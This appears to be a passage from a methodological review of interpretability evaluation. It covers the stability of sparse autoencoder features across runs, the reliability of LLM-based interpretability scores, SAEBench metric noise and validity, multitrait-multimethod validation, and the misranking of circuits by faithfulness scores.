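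*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that consistency and correctness often go together. Its method, ConSDL, has no learned encoder. For each activation, it searches for the few dictionary directions that reconstruct it best, then updates the dictionary using the result. ConSDL recovered the true features almost perfectly in 16 artificial settings. Across these settings and seven methods, the consistency of the decoder directions between runs correlated at 0.90 with how well they matched the true ones. Part of this correlation probably arises because larger dictionaries and rarer features make both recovery and agreement harder. The correlation is also little evidence about methods that force runs to agree, such as by giving them the same starting weights.

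ConSDL's results on CLIP, a model that links images and text, show that a dictionary can become more consistent between runs by representing fewer distinct things. Without the penalty that discourages similar directions, the average similarity between runs was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the full method. But 5,564 of the 12,288 features in the version without the penalty were near-duplicates of others, compared with one in the full method. Duplicates of a common feature are easy to match between runs, so they can raise the average similarity.

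Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many SAEs, removed duplicates, kept the features that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable features. During this training, however, some features drifted towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that unstable directions can help reconstruction. Discarding them might improve agreement across runs but leave out part of what the model represents.

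Anyone who trains for consistency should start each run from different weights and vary the data order. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the shares of dead and duplicate features alongside stability across seeds. Weight regularization most needs to be compared with an ordinary SAE that has the same number of live features, using Li's test to check whether recurring features also have the same effects.

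## Auditing the scores used to rank features and dictionaries

Matching features across runs shows whether a dictionary is stable, but not whether its features are easy to interpret or useful. Researchers judge those qualities with evaluation scores, which they use to choose features to study and to argue that one SAE design is better than another. Two audits from 2026 examined these scores. One scored the same features repeatedly under different conditions, and the other tested a popular suite of scores for whole dictionaries.

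### How automatic scoring works

People can't read examples for tens of thousands of features, so researchers use two language models instead. An explainer describes each feature from texts that activate it, and a scorer uses the description to predict how the feature responds to a set of texts. The score increases with the accuracy of the predictions.

The explainer and the scorer should be given different texts, because otherwise a description that just listed the explainer's examples would score well. Gerasimov and colleagues gave the explainer 15 texts per feature, including the ten with the highest activations, and gave the scorer 14 others, including two chosen at random.

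Four scores are in common use:

- **Simulation:** the scorer predicts how strongly the feature is active, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.
- **Detection:** the scorer decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each text.
- **Fuzzing:** some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marks fit the description.
- **Purity:** the scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept. The score is high if the texts that express it are also the ones that activate the feature most.

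*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) advises using detection and fuzzing together. A description that names the right tokens but ignores their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

The way researchers cut and mark the texts can also reveal the answers. Besides the cue from the number of marks, Chen found that the texts stored on Neuronpedia are short windows centred on the point of highest activation. In 91% of the activating examples, the peak fell on the middle token. A rule that ignores the description and predicts activity only on that token had an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best result that such a rule achieves on the same texts.

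### What changes a feature's score

Van der Ben and colleagues scored about 250 features at a time from Pythia-160M and from Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. They used Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout and changed one condition at a time:

- **corpus:** two collections of general text (the Pile and C4), Wikipedia, or computer code;
- **draw:** five random sets of ten texts from each feature's 100 most activating ones;
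- **explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini;
- **paraphrase:** the original description or one of three rewordings;
- **architecture:** three SAE designs.

Features from different SAEs don't correspond, so ICCs were possible only for the first four conditions. The table gives those for Pythia.

| Changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
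| Draw | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

On Apertus, simulation and detection both reached 0.93 across paraphrases, while no score exceeded 0.16 across draws.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the ten highest-scoring features under each pair of conditions. They divided the Jaccard index by its value for random choices, which is k / (2N − k) for the top k of N features. A ratio of 1 means the overlap is no better than chance. For simulation on Pythia, the ratio was 0.8 across draws and 28 across paraphrases.

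The wording of the description matters much less than the choice of texts. But the 0.86 for paraphrases is also inflated, because the scorer saw the same texts for every paraphrase, which makes the texts a hidden facet.

### One feature, five draws

Feature 2208 in the Pythia dictionary is the clearest example of the problem. The explainer described it in nearly the same words on all five draws, as algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

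| Draw | Feature 2208 | Average of all features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 4 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| 5 | −0.18 | −0.12 |

Since the descriptions hardly changed, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the changes in score to the texts used for scoring. The second column of scores also shows that feature 2208 was within 0.1 of the average on four of the five draws, so much of the change in its score was shared with the other features.

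That is odd, because if the draws were made independently for each feature, the differences between them should have averaged out over more than 200 features. On Apertus, the averages for the five draws even came in the same order. Perhaps each draw's random seed selected the same positions from every feature's list of top texts.

The ICC used here counts such shared shifts as error, although they don't change the order of the features. This also explains how the coefficient could fall below zero without the rankings reversing. A rough correction for the shared shifts, based on the published averages and standard deviations, gives the simulation scores a reliability across draws of about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, which is still very low. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the Pythia scores would have to be averaged over about 30 draws to reach a reliability of 0.80.

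Part of the noise may come from how van der Ben and colleagues implemented simulation. They describe it as a prediction for every token, but in the prompt they print, they ask for one number per text. Correlations between unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of 0.33 over ten pairs and 0.23 over 20. Within each draw, the features' simulation scores had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35, so chance could account for most of the differences between them. If so, the near-zero ICC is stronger evidence against scoring with a handful of texts than against simulation in general.

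### Little spread, and features that belong to a domain

Fuzzing had low ICCs under every condition, including paraphrase. Its average score on Pythia was between 0.53 and 0.57, and chance is 0.5, so the scorer was close to guessing and scores could vary little between features. The language models that Chen examined did much better on Neuronpedia's fuzzing data. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing should not be used on its own, but their results may not apply to versions of the test that work better.

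With yes-or-no answers on ten activating texts and ten others, a detection score can only change in steps of 0.05. Across draws, the features' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.055, hardly more than one step. This makes a low ICC more likely but can't fully explain it, because the spread was just as narrow in the explainer experiment, where the ICC was 0.75.

Low agreement between corpora may reflect differences in the text rather than error, since a feature that responds to something common in one kind of text and rare in another should score differently on the two. One Pythia feature got a description about bacteria and infections on the Pile and a description about computer viruses on code. Another feature scored 0.81 on the Pile and 0.44 on Wikipedia.

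Van der Ben and colleagues reply that scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. However, each change of corpus also changed the example texts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the corpus from the effect of sampling different texts. Drawing two or more samples from each corpus would separate them.

### Does the pipeline matter more than the architecture?

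Their most prominent finding is that scoring choices account for more of the variance than the SAE's architecture does. Some of the shares differ between the text and the results table. For simulation on Pythia, for example, the draw's share is 59% in the text and 50% in the table. The table's figures are the better ones to use because they come with confidence intervals. In the table, architecture accounts for 0% to 3% of the variance in seven of the eight combinations of score and model, and 15% for detection on Apertus.

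Generalizability theory gives several reasons to be careful with these shares. The published model adds up separate effects for the feature, corpus, draw, explainer and architecture, but it has no interactions or residual, so it leaves out the terms that change the order of the features. The shares in the table also add up to about 100% without the variance between features, so they can't be used to calculate a generalizability coefficient. Most of the interactions could not have been estimated anyway, because each experiment changed one condition on a partly different set of features.

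The comparison with architecture is also a problem because the table attributes 2% of the variance to architecture and 38% to corpus, even though average simulation scores varied more across architectures. On Pythia, the averages for the three architectures were 0.60, 0.68 and 0.76, a standard deviation of 0.08, while the standard deviation across the four corpora was 0.06. The corpus share probably includes changes in the scores of individual features, which the architecture experiment could not detect because its features could not be matched.

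Van der Ben and colleagues did not test whether some texts favour one SAE design over another, which is what matters when comparing designs on the same texts. Their warning about comparing scores from different papers is much better supported, because the draw of texts alone moved the average simulation score on Pythia by 0.65, four times the largest gap between architectures.

They recommend repeating the scoring on several draws and reporting the ICC, the overlap in top features between draws, or both. Researchers who only want to rank features should use a form of the ICC that ignores score shifts shared by all features.

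### Reseeding a fixed dictionary

Most published comparisons of SAE designs use averages over many features, and many use the same suite of tests. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, released the suite together with more than 200 SAEs. Besides automatic interpretability and measures of reconstruction, it includes:

- **Sparse probing:** the test picks the few features that best distinguish, say, French text from other text, and trains a classifier on those features alone. A later variant, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five.
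- **RAVEL:** the test edits features to change one fact in the model's predictions, such as which country Paris is in, while leaving others alone, such as the language spoken there. The disentanglement score averages success at both.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** a classifier learns professions from data in which profession and gender always go together. The test removes the features most associated with gender and measures how much the classifier improves.
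- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** the test removes the features most important for recognising one profession, and measures how much more this harms the classifier for that profession than the classifiers for others.

Karvonen and colleagues required every test to be deterministic so that other teams could reproduce the results. Fixing the seed makes a test deterministic, but it also makes the seed a hidden facet. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each test five times on one published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, with a new seed each time.

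| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
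| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column is the gap that two SAEs need before a researcher who tested each of them once can tell their scores apart. If one score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of s√2. With s known exactly, 95% of chance differences would be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s. But s is itself an estimate from only five runs, so Chanin replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the value from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

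minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s = 3.93s

A gap of 0.005 on sae-probes is not enough to call one SAE better, since the threshold is 0.008. Averaging over several evaluation seeds lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula gives about 2.3s with three seeds per SAE and 1.5s with five. The paper gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from the formula. The threshold is meant for a single planned comparison. Ten SAEs make 45 pairs, and even if all ten were equally good, a few pairs would probably differ by more than the threshold.

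RAVEL's disentanglement score averages two parts, how effective an edit is and how selective it is. Across seeds, the parts had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but their average had a standard deviation of only 0.001. The errors in the two parts must almost cancel, so seeds that make the edit more effective also make it less selective. A measure of effectiveness alone is therefore much noisier than the combined score.

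Automatic interpretability looks much more reliable in Chanin's audit than in the other one, mainly because Chanin's figure is for an average over 1,000 features. When Chanin kept the same 1,000 features in every run, the standard deviation of that average was 0.002. If the errors are independent between features, this is compatible with an error of about 0.002 × √1,000 = 0.06 in each feature's score.

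### Variants, training seeds and snapshots

The minimum reliable difference shows whether two particular dictionaries differ on a score, but showing that one training recipe is better than another also requires new training seeds. To test this, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, a design in which the first features must also reconstruct the activations on their own. The variants differed in one training setting. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds and scored each run at nine points during training, giving 108 values for each of 34 metrics.

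The variance of each metric then had three parts: differences between the variants' averages, differences between training seeds within a variant, and changes from one snapshot to the next. In simulations of pure noise, the first part exceeded 20% of the total less than once in 1,000 trials. Seven of the 34 metrics passed that mark:

| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
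| Share of features that are alive | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| Cosine similarity of the reconstruction | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Variance explained | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 25% | 26% | 49% |

RAVEL's place on this list is doubtful. If the variants were equally good, their averages over three seeds would still differ by chance, with a variance about a third of that between seeds. On RAVEL, the variance between the variants' averages was only about three times this chance level, and a ratio that large would occur by chance roughly one time in ten. The ranking of the variants also changed a lot from seed to seed, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. For the two sae-probes metrics, the variance between variants was eight to ten times the chance level.

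As Chanin notes, the snapshot part includes real improvement during training as well as noise, so the share for variants is too low for metrics that improve steadily.

For nine of the 34 metrics, a different variant ranked first under each of the three seeds. If the four variants were equally good, this would happen 38% of the time, or for about 13 metrics. Chanin therefore treats the result as an illustration and not as separate evidence. It shows that a researcher who trains each variant only once could announce a winner that would change with another seed.

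Very different SAEs are easier to tell apart. For a second set, Chanin trained two Matryoshka SAEs and two BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 on this set, compared with 0.08 on the four similar variants. The metrics give broadly similar rankings when SAEs differ this much, but researchers usually want to detect smaller differences.

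### Scores that fall during training

An SAE should generally get better as it trains, so a score that keeps falling is suspect. On the second set, TPP fell for all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more features. SCR with ten features removed, one of its standard settings, fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Over the 1.4 billion tokens that Chanin analysed, these declines total about 0.09 and 0.05, both above the minimum reliable difference of 0.031.

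This evidence holds only if training improves whatever the score measures. Training does improve reconstruction, but Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction doesn't reliably bring better results on other tests. A dictionary could in principle get worse at separating gender from profession as it gets better at reconstruction. To settle the question, researchers need a dictionary whose quality is known.

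### A dictionary with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from a known set of features. The set contains 16,384 features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. Each activation is the sum of about 34 features on average, with random strengths. Some features are common and others rare, and two-thirds of all the features form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

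Chanin used these data to train 35 SAEs with 4,096 features each, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity. One measure of their true quality is the average absolute cosine similarity between each learned direction and the true direction it is paired with. Another is whether each learned feature is active at the same times as its true counterpart. Chanin then built artificial versions of the probing, TPP and SCR tests, with questions such as whether feature 1,347 is active. This approach can't test RAVEL, which needs a real language model, or automatic interpretability, which needs real text.

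The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the match with the true directions. The number of features is how many the probe could use or the test removed. The sparse probing row is for combinations of two or three true features.

| Score | Fewest features | Middle setting | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
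| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best, but it stops distinguishing good SAEs from better ones. With 16 features and questions about a single true feature, nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, while the SAEs' match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) ranked better dictionaries lower when 500 features were removed. Even when only ten were removed, a perfect dictionary built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries.

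The results for TPP are harder to interpret. With 500 features removed, TPP scores correlated fairly well with the true quality of SAEs on artificial data, but fell as SAEs trained on Gemma. With ten removed, the scores rose during training but did not correlate with true quality. Either the artificial data differ from real activations in a way that affects TPP, or the amount of training is a poor proxy for quality. TPP also correlated with quality, at 0.42 to 0.75, when the questions concerned rare features that the SAEs had no room to learn, which suggests that it responds to something other than how well the SAEs learned their own features. Chanin recommends against using TPP or SCR, and TPP's inconsistency is reason enough to avoid it.

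These correlations are limited evidence because the 35 SAEs are not independent, and a score that only tracked sparsity could correlate with quality across them. Chanin also repeated the test on three altered versions of the artificial data, where SCR's correlation with quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. But each value comes from only five trained SAEs, and rank correlations over five objects vary that much by chance.

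In another test, which needs no artificial data, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a real SAE, so that each feature still responded to the same inputs but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The automatic interpretability score stayed at 0.790 and sparse probing barely changed, while RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290 and SCR from 0.208 to about zero. Automatic interpretability and sparse probing assess only what activates a feature, so a high score on either is no evidence that steering with the feature's decoder direction will have the described effect.

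### Repeatable, discriminating and correct

A score's noise, its ability to distinguish dictionaries, and its agreement with the true directions are separate properties. In the table below, noise is the standard deviation across evaluation seeds as a percentage of the mean. Discrimination is the spread among the four very different SAEs divided by the typical fluctuation between snapshots. The last column repeats the correlations with the true directions.

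| Score | Noise | Discrimination | Agreement with truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic interpretability | 0.5% | 1.8 | Not tested |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 1.2% | 4.2 | 0.48 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 4.4% | 3.5 to 3.9 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 6.2% | 1.5 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 500 features removed | 2.8% | 1.1 to 1.6 | 0.60 |

Automatic interpretability has the least noise of these five but is among the worst at distinguishing the SAEs, because the SAEs' average scores were so similar.

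Reconstruction error discriminates far better than any of them, at 14.2, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it can favour the wrong design. On their artificial data, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite reconstructing the activations poorly, while SAEs that choose features one at a time reconstructed the activations well without learning the true features.

Rerunning a test is faster than training more dictionaries, but often less useful. Training one of the Matryoshka variants took about three hours on a single GPU, while rerunning SCR took 20 to 40 minutes. But training seeds accounted for 45% of the variance in SCR with ten features removed, and the variants for only 9%. Rerunning SCR on the same dictionaries would not reduce the variance from training seeds, so a claim about a training recipe requires more trained dictionaries, all scored on the same texts.

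## Gathering evidence that a method measures what it claims

When the data isn't artificial, researchers have to combine several kinds of indirect evidence to argue that a method is valid. Before they gather any, they have to decide exactly what the explanation claims.

### Faithful to what?

The claim that a circuit explains how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John might mean only that the circuit gives the same answers as the full model. It might also mean that the model computes its answers through the circuit's edges. This is harder to show, because a circuit can match the model's outputs without containing the mechanism the model uses.

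The claim must also specify the set of inputs it covers. Rai and colleagues point out that a highly faithful circuit can combine several distinct mechanisms, each of which the model uses on some of the prompts. Their alternative, data-driven circuit discovery, first groups prompts that the model seems to process similarly and then finds one circuit for each group. Without this grouping, a researcher can still claim that the circuit reproduces the model's average behaviour on that mix of prompts, but not that it describes a single mechanism.

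Finally, the researcher must choose what replaces the signals outside the circuit, usually activations from other prompts (resampling), average activations or zeros. Faithfulness scores depend on this choice. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) cites a case in which an intervention changed the output through a dormant pathway instead of the one under study. A faithfulness of 87% therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the prompts and the type of replacement.

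### Disputes about the concept and about its measurement

When two tests of faithfulness disagree, it's tempting to assume that one of them is inaccurate. Shanklin and colleagues separate three possible reasons:

- People may disagree about the concept. One might call an explanation faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it, another if removing what it names lowers the model's score.
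- They may share a concept but specify it differently, by attributing different claims to the same explanation.
- They may agree on the exact quantity and estimate it with procedures that make different errors.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing criteria in a common form to find out why they disagree. Each criterion defines a set of altered inputs, specifies what change in the output would count in the explanation's favour, and combines the results into one number. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, for example, test different claims, so more data would never make them agree. The researchers conclude that the disagreement is mostly due to such differences in specification, and that evaluators should ask which claim suits the explanation's use.

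The main example is the notice an American lender must send giving its principal reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values, which divides joint effects among the factors involved, gives 2 points each to the first two factors. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the reasons on the notice. The notice reflects a faithful division of responsibility, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what to fix or check for errors.

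The argument is less conclusive for circuits. The common form allows only criteria that judge an explanation by the model's outputs, which partly ensures that all eight share a concept. But circuit researchers often disagree about what the concept is, since some want a circuit to match the model's behaviour and others want it to match its computation.

Researchers can tell the second kind of disagreement from the third by adding prompts or replacing an approximation with the exact calculation. If the two metrics then come closer together, as EAP and exact patching should, the gap was measurement error. If the gap remains, the metrics define different quantities, and a low correlation between them is not evidence against either.

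### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Different methods of testing the same claim should agree. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats reliability and validity as two regions of one continuum. Both are agreement between attempts to measure the same trait, but the methods are as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Agreement between two SAEs that differ only in their seed is near the reliability end, while agreement between an SAE feature and a probe for the same concept is closer to the validity end.

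Agreement isn't enough, because measures of different things can also agree. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's character by their classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13. The classmates were probably rating a general impression of each child. The word-association test was unreliable, but correcting for attenuation raises the correlation between the two measures of courtesy only to 0.27, and it raises the correlation between the classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty to 0.91.

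Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend measuring several traits with several methods and putting all the correlations in one matrix. They look for four things:

1. Different methods agree about the same trait.
2. This agreement is higher than the correlation between measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. It is also higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method.
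4. The traits relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method measures them.

In interpretability, the traits can be circuits. The table below is an invented example for GPT-2 small, with one circuit for the Mary-and-John task ("names") and one for completing a year ("years"). The first method scores each edge by patching. The second trains a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each edge, so that the masked model behaves like the full one while using as few edges as possible. Each entry is the correlation between two sets of edge scores. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, estimated from separate batches of prompts.

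| | Names, patching | Years, patching | Names, mask | Years, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, patching | (0.90) | | | |
| Years, patching | 0.40 | (0.88) | | |
| Names, mask | 0.60 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Years, mask | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.35 | (0.82) |

The two methods' scores correlate at 0.60 on the names circuit and 0.55 on the years circuit. Correlations between the two circuits are lower when the method is the same (0.40 and 0.35) and lowest when the methods differ (0.20 and 0.18), which is the order Campbell and Fiske require. If patching scores had correlated at 0.70 across the two circuits, they would have reflected the method, or components common to both tasks, more than anything specific to one task. Testing the fourth criterion takes at least three circuits, because two circuits have only one relation between them and so no pattern to compare.

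Two tasks may really use some of the same edges, which raises the correlations between their circuits even if the methods have no faults, so it's best to include some tasks that should have little in common.

Unequal reliabilities can also distort the comparison, since noise lowers a method's correlations with everything else. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) correct the correlations for measurement error and then test each criterion statistically. They keep Campbell and Fiske's simple comparisons partly because the most complete statistical model, which has a separate factor for every trait and every method, often can't be fitted, even to simulated data generated to suit it.

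### How a shared bias mimics agreement

Suppose both methods overrate edges that carry large activations, whatever the task. The correlation between methods for the same circuit might then be 0.70, the correlation between circuits for the same method 0.65, and the correlation when both differ 0.60. Only about 0.10 of the agreement between methods would be specific to the circuit, compared with about 0.40 in the table. A researcher who calculated only the first correlation would see it rise from 0.60 in the table to 0.70, and would think the evidence had improved. Campbell and Fiske call the evidence that comes from comparing these correlations relative validity, and suggest that it may be the most anyone can hope for in practice.

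The matrix will not reveal a bias that both methods share but that differs between tasks. Suppose both methods use the same altered sentences, and the alteration changes both a name and its length. Both methods will then give credit to edges that respond to length. They will agree more about the names circuit but not about the years circuit, as they would if they were both right. To expose this kind of bias, researchers need a method that uses different alterations or none.

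*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, often correlated no more strongly than benchmarks for different capabilities. In some cases, benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring format agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept. Accuracy on BBQ, a test for social bias, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

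Desai and colleagues also found weak correlations among benchmarks for the same safety concept, but they don't conclude that the benchmarks are invalid. The benchmarks' developers may have defined the concept in different but legitimate ways, which Shanklin and colleagues would call a disagreement about specification.

### An early application to features and neurons

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, applied most of this programme to 100 neurons and 100 SAE features from Pythia-70M. They measured faithfulness in seven ways. For each, they either shifted the activations slightly towards the feature or removed the feature, then recorded a change in the output, such as the change in the predicted word's score.

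They also tested several measures of readability, or how easily people can understand a feature. Most checked whether the words connected with a feature belong together. Another, LLM-Score, was an early simulation score.

Li and colleagues ran each measure twice and correlated the results, and also calculated Cronbach's alpha across ten batches of text. They dropped four measures with a reliability below 0.9. LLM-Score was below the threshold when repeated, while one measure of faithfulness and two measures of readability based on how often words occur together were below it on alpha. Only LLM-Score could give different results when repeated, because the other measures were deterministic.

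Among the remaining measures, faithfulness measures correlated with each other at about 0.5 on average and with readability measures at 0 to 0.3, as expected if the two properties are distinct. But some of the agreement among faithfulness measures probably came from shared procedures, since they agreed more when they altered the activations in the same way or recorded the same kind of output change. Two kinds of measure differed only in whether they tracked the predicted word or the correct word, which are often the same in a well-trained model.

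The SAE features also did better than the neurons on every measure in the comparison. If Li and colleagues pooled the two groups, that difference alone would have raised all the correlations.

Finally, three people rated the readability of the same neurons and features. The table compares the dropped LLM-Score with IN-EmbCos, the retained measure that best matched their ratings of input readability. IN-EmbCos measures the similarity in meaning of a feature's most activating words and their context.

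| Correlation with human ratings | LLM-Score (dropped) | IN-EmbCos (kept) |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Spearman | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Pearson | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The measure that failed the reliability test was about as good as the best one that passed. Under the attenuation formula, reliability only limits how high a measure's correlation can be, although Li and colleagues describe it as a premise of validity. A Pearson correlation of 0.70 requires a reliability of at least 0.70², or 0.49, so a measure with a reliability far below 0.9 can still reach it.

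The dropped measure might be the better of the two. Suppose, for illustration, that LLM-Score had a reliability of 0.70. Averaging four runs would raise its reliability to 0.90 by the Spearman-Brown formula, enough to pass the cutoff. The expected correlation with the human ratings would rise from 0.70 to 0.80. Averaging would not improve a deterministic measure, because it gives the same score every time it is run on the same text.

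A cutoff for single runs can therefore eliminate a measure that would be reliable enough if its scores were averaged over several runs. Cost is a better reason to prefer IN-EmbCos. LLM-Score cost about $1 per concept, so four runs on all 200 concepts would have cost about $800.

### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

A faithfulness score can also fail at its most common use, choosing between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* starts from published circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models and replaces anywhere from one component to 75% of each circuit with components from outside it. This produces many circuits of equal size without using any discovery method.

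They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by comparing its full output distribution with the model's. On another 100 prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the model's answer or, for the year task, a valid year. They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second test. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for 50,535 pairs.

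| Replacement used for the faithfulness score | Misranked pairs | Median loss in answers (points) | Misranked with a loss of 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 5.7% | 1.0 | 0.7% |
| Mean | 15.5% | 3.0 | 5.9% |
| Zero | 32.1% | 14.1 | 21.0% |

The second test always used resampling, which favors faithfulness scores that also use it. Part of the increase down the table therefore comes from disagreement between two kinds of intervention. The typical loss under resampling is also small. The researchers ran each prompt with three different replacements, so a loss of one point is three answers out of 300, which could easily be chance. The large losses under zero replacement are much harder to attribute to chance.

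The score also misranked circuits found by real discovery methods. Among circuits from four methods on the same tasks, it ranked 18.0% of pairs wrongly under resampling, 27.6% under mean replacement and 41.2% under zero replacement. Two other faithfulness scores, based on the gap between right and wrong answers, had similar errors. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher. The three scores were computed from the same runs, with the same signals replaced, so their agreement added little independent evidence.

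The researchers attribute the problem to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit receive signals from the rest of the model, and replacing those signals changes what the components compute. A circuit can therefore score well because it happens to tolerate the replacements. To test this explanation, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the model's original signals at some places outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations for each pair. In 96 pairs, at least one combination corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

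This is good evidence that context matters, though a search with 50 attempts will sometimes reverse a close ranking by luck. To estimate how often this happens, one could apply the same restorations to correctly ranked pairs and count how many become wrong. The researchers also warn that restored signals may contain information the circuit could not have computed. Restoration can therefore help diagnose a bad ranking, but it doesn't provide a better faithfulness score. Until one exists, researchers can compare circuits under at least two kinds of replacement and check their answers on new prompts.

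Published circuits can also be an unreliable standard. On one of the four tasks, completing the documentation of a Python function, the published circuit gave the same answer as the model on only 34% of the new prompts. Three of the four discovery methods did slightly better on average.

### Checklists

*MechRL* (2026) proposes three checks for a new circuit. The circuit should contain the components that earlier human analysis identified, removing it should destroy the behaviour, and a random circuit of the same size should be unfaithful. The first check is only as reliable as the earlier analysis. The third is easy to pass, because almost any sensible search will beat a random choice of edges. By Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, a circuit that the same method found for a different task would be a more informative comparison than a random one.

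The Mechanistic Validity framework, published as a website, is broader. Its measurement checklist covers reliability, invariance, baselines, sensitivity, calibration and how much of the concept a score captures. Three of its recommendations are especially useful here.

**Baselines.** The framework recommends comparing every score with the scores from random vectors and from the same model before training. Its main example is interchange intervention accuracy. To calculate this, a researcher trains a map between a model's activations and a variable in a proposed algorithm, swaps the matching part of the activations between two inputs, and counts how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The framework cites a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a flexible enough map gets nearly perfect scores even on an untrained model. Like a control task for a probe, the untrained baseline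 shows how much of the score the map could have produced by itself.

**Held-out prompts.** Researchers should set some prompts aside before they search for a circuit, then evaluate the circuit only on those prompts. Anani and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can look faithful on the data used to find them but fail on other data.

**Invariance.** A score should mean the same thing in different models. If one model scores higher than another, its mechanism may be stronger, or the method may work differently in the two models. Psychometricians test whether an equal change in the underlying quantity moves the score equally in both groups. As an easier substitute, the framework suggests testing at least two models, each with its own untrained baseline.

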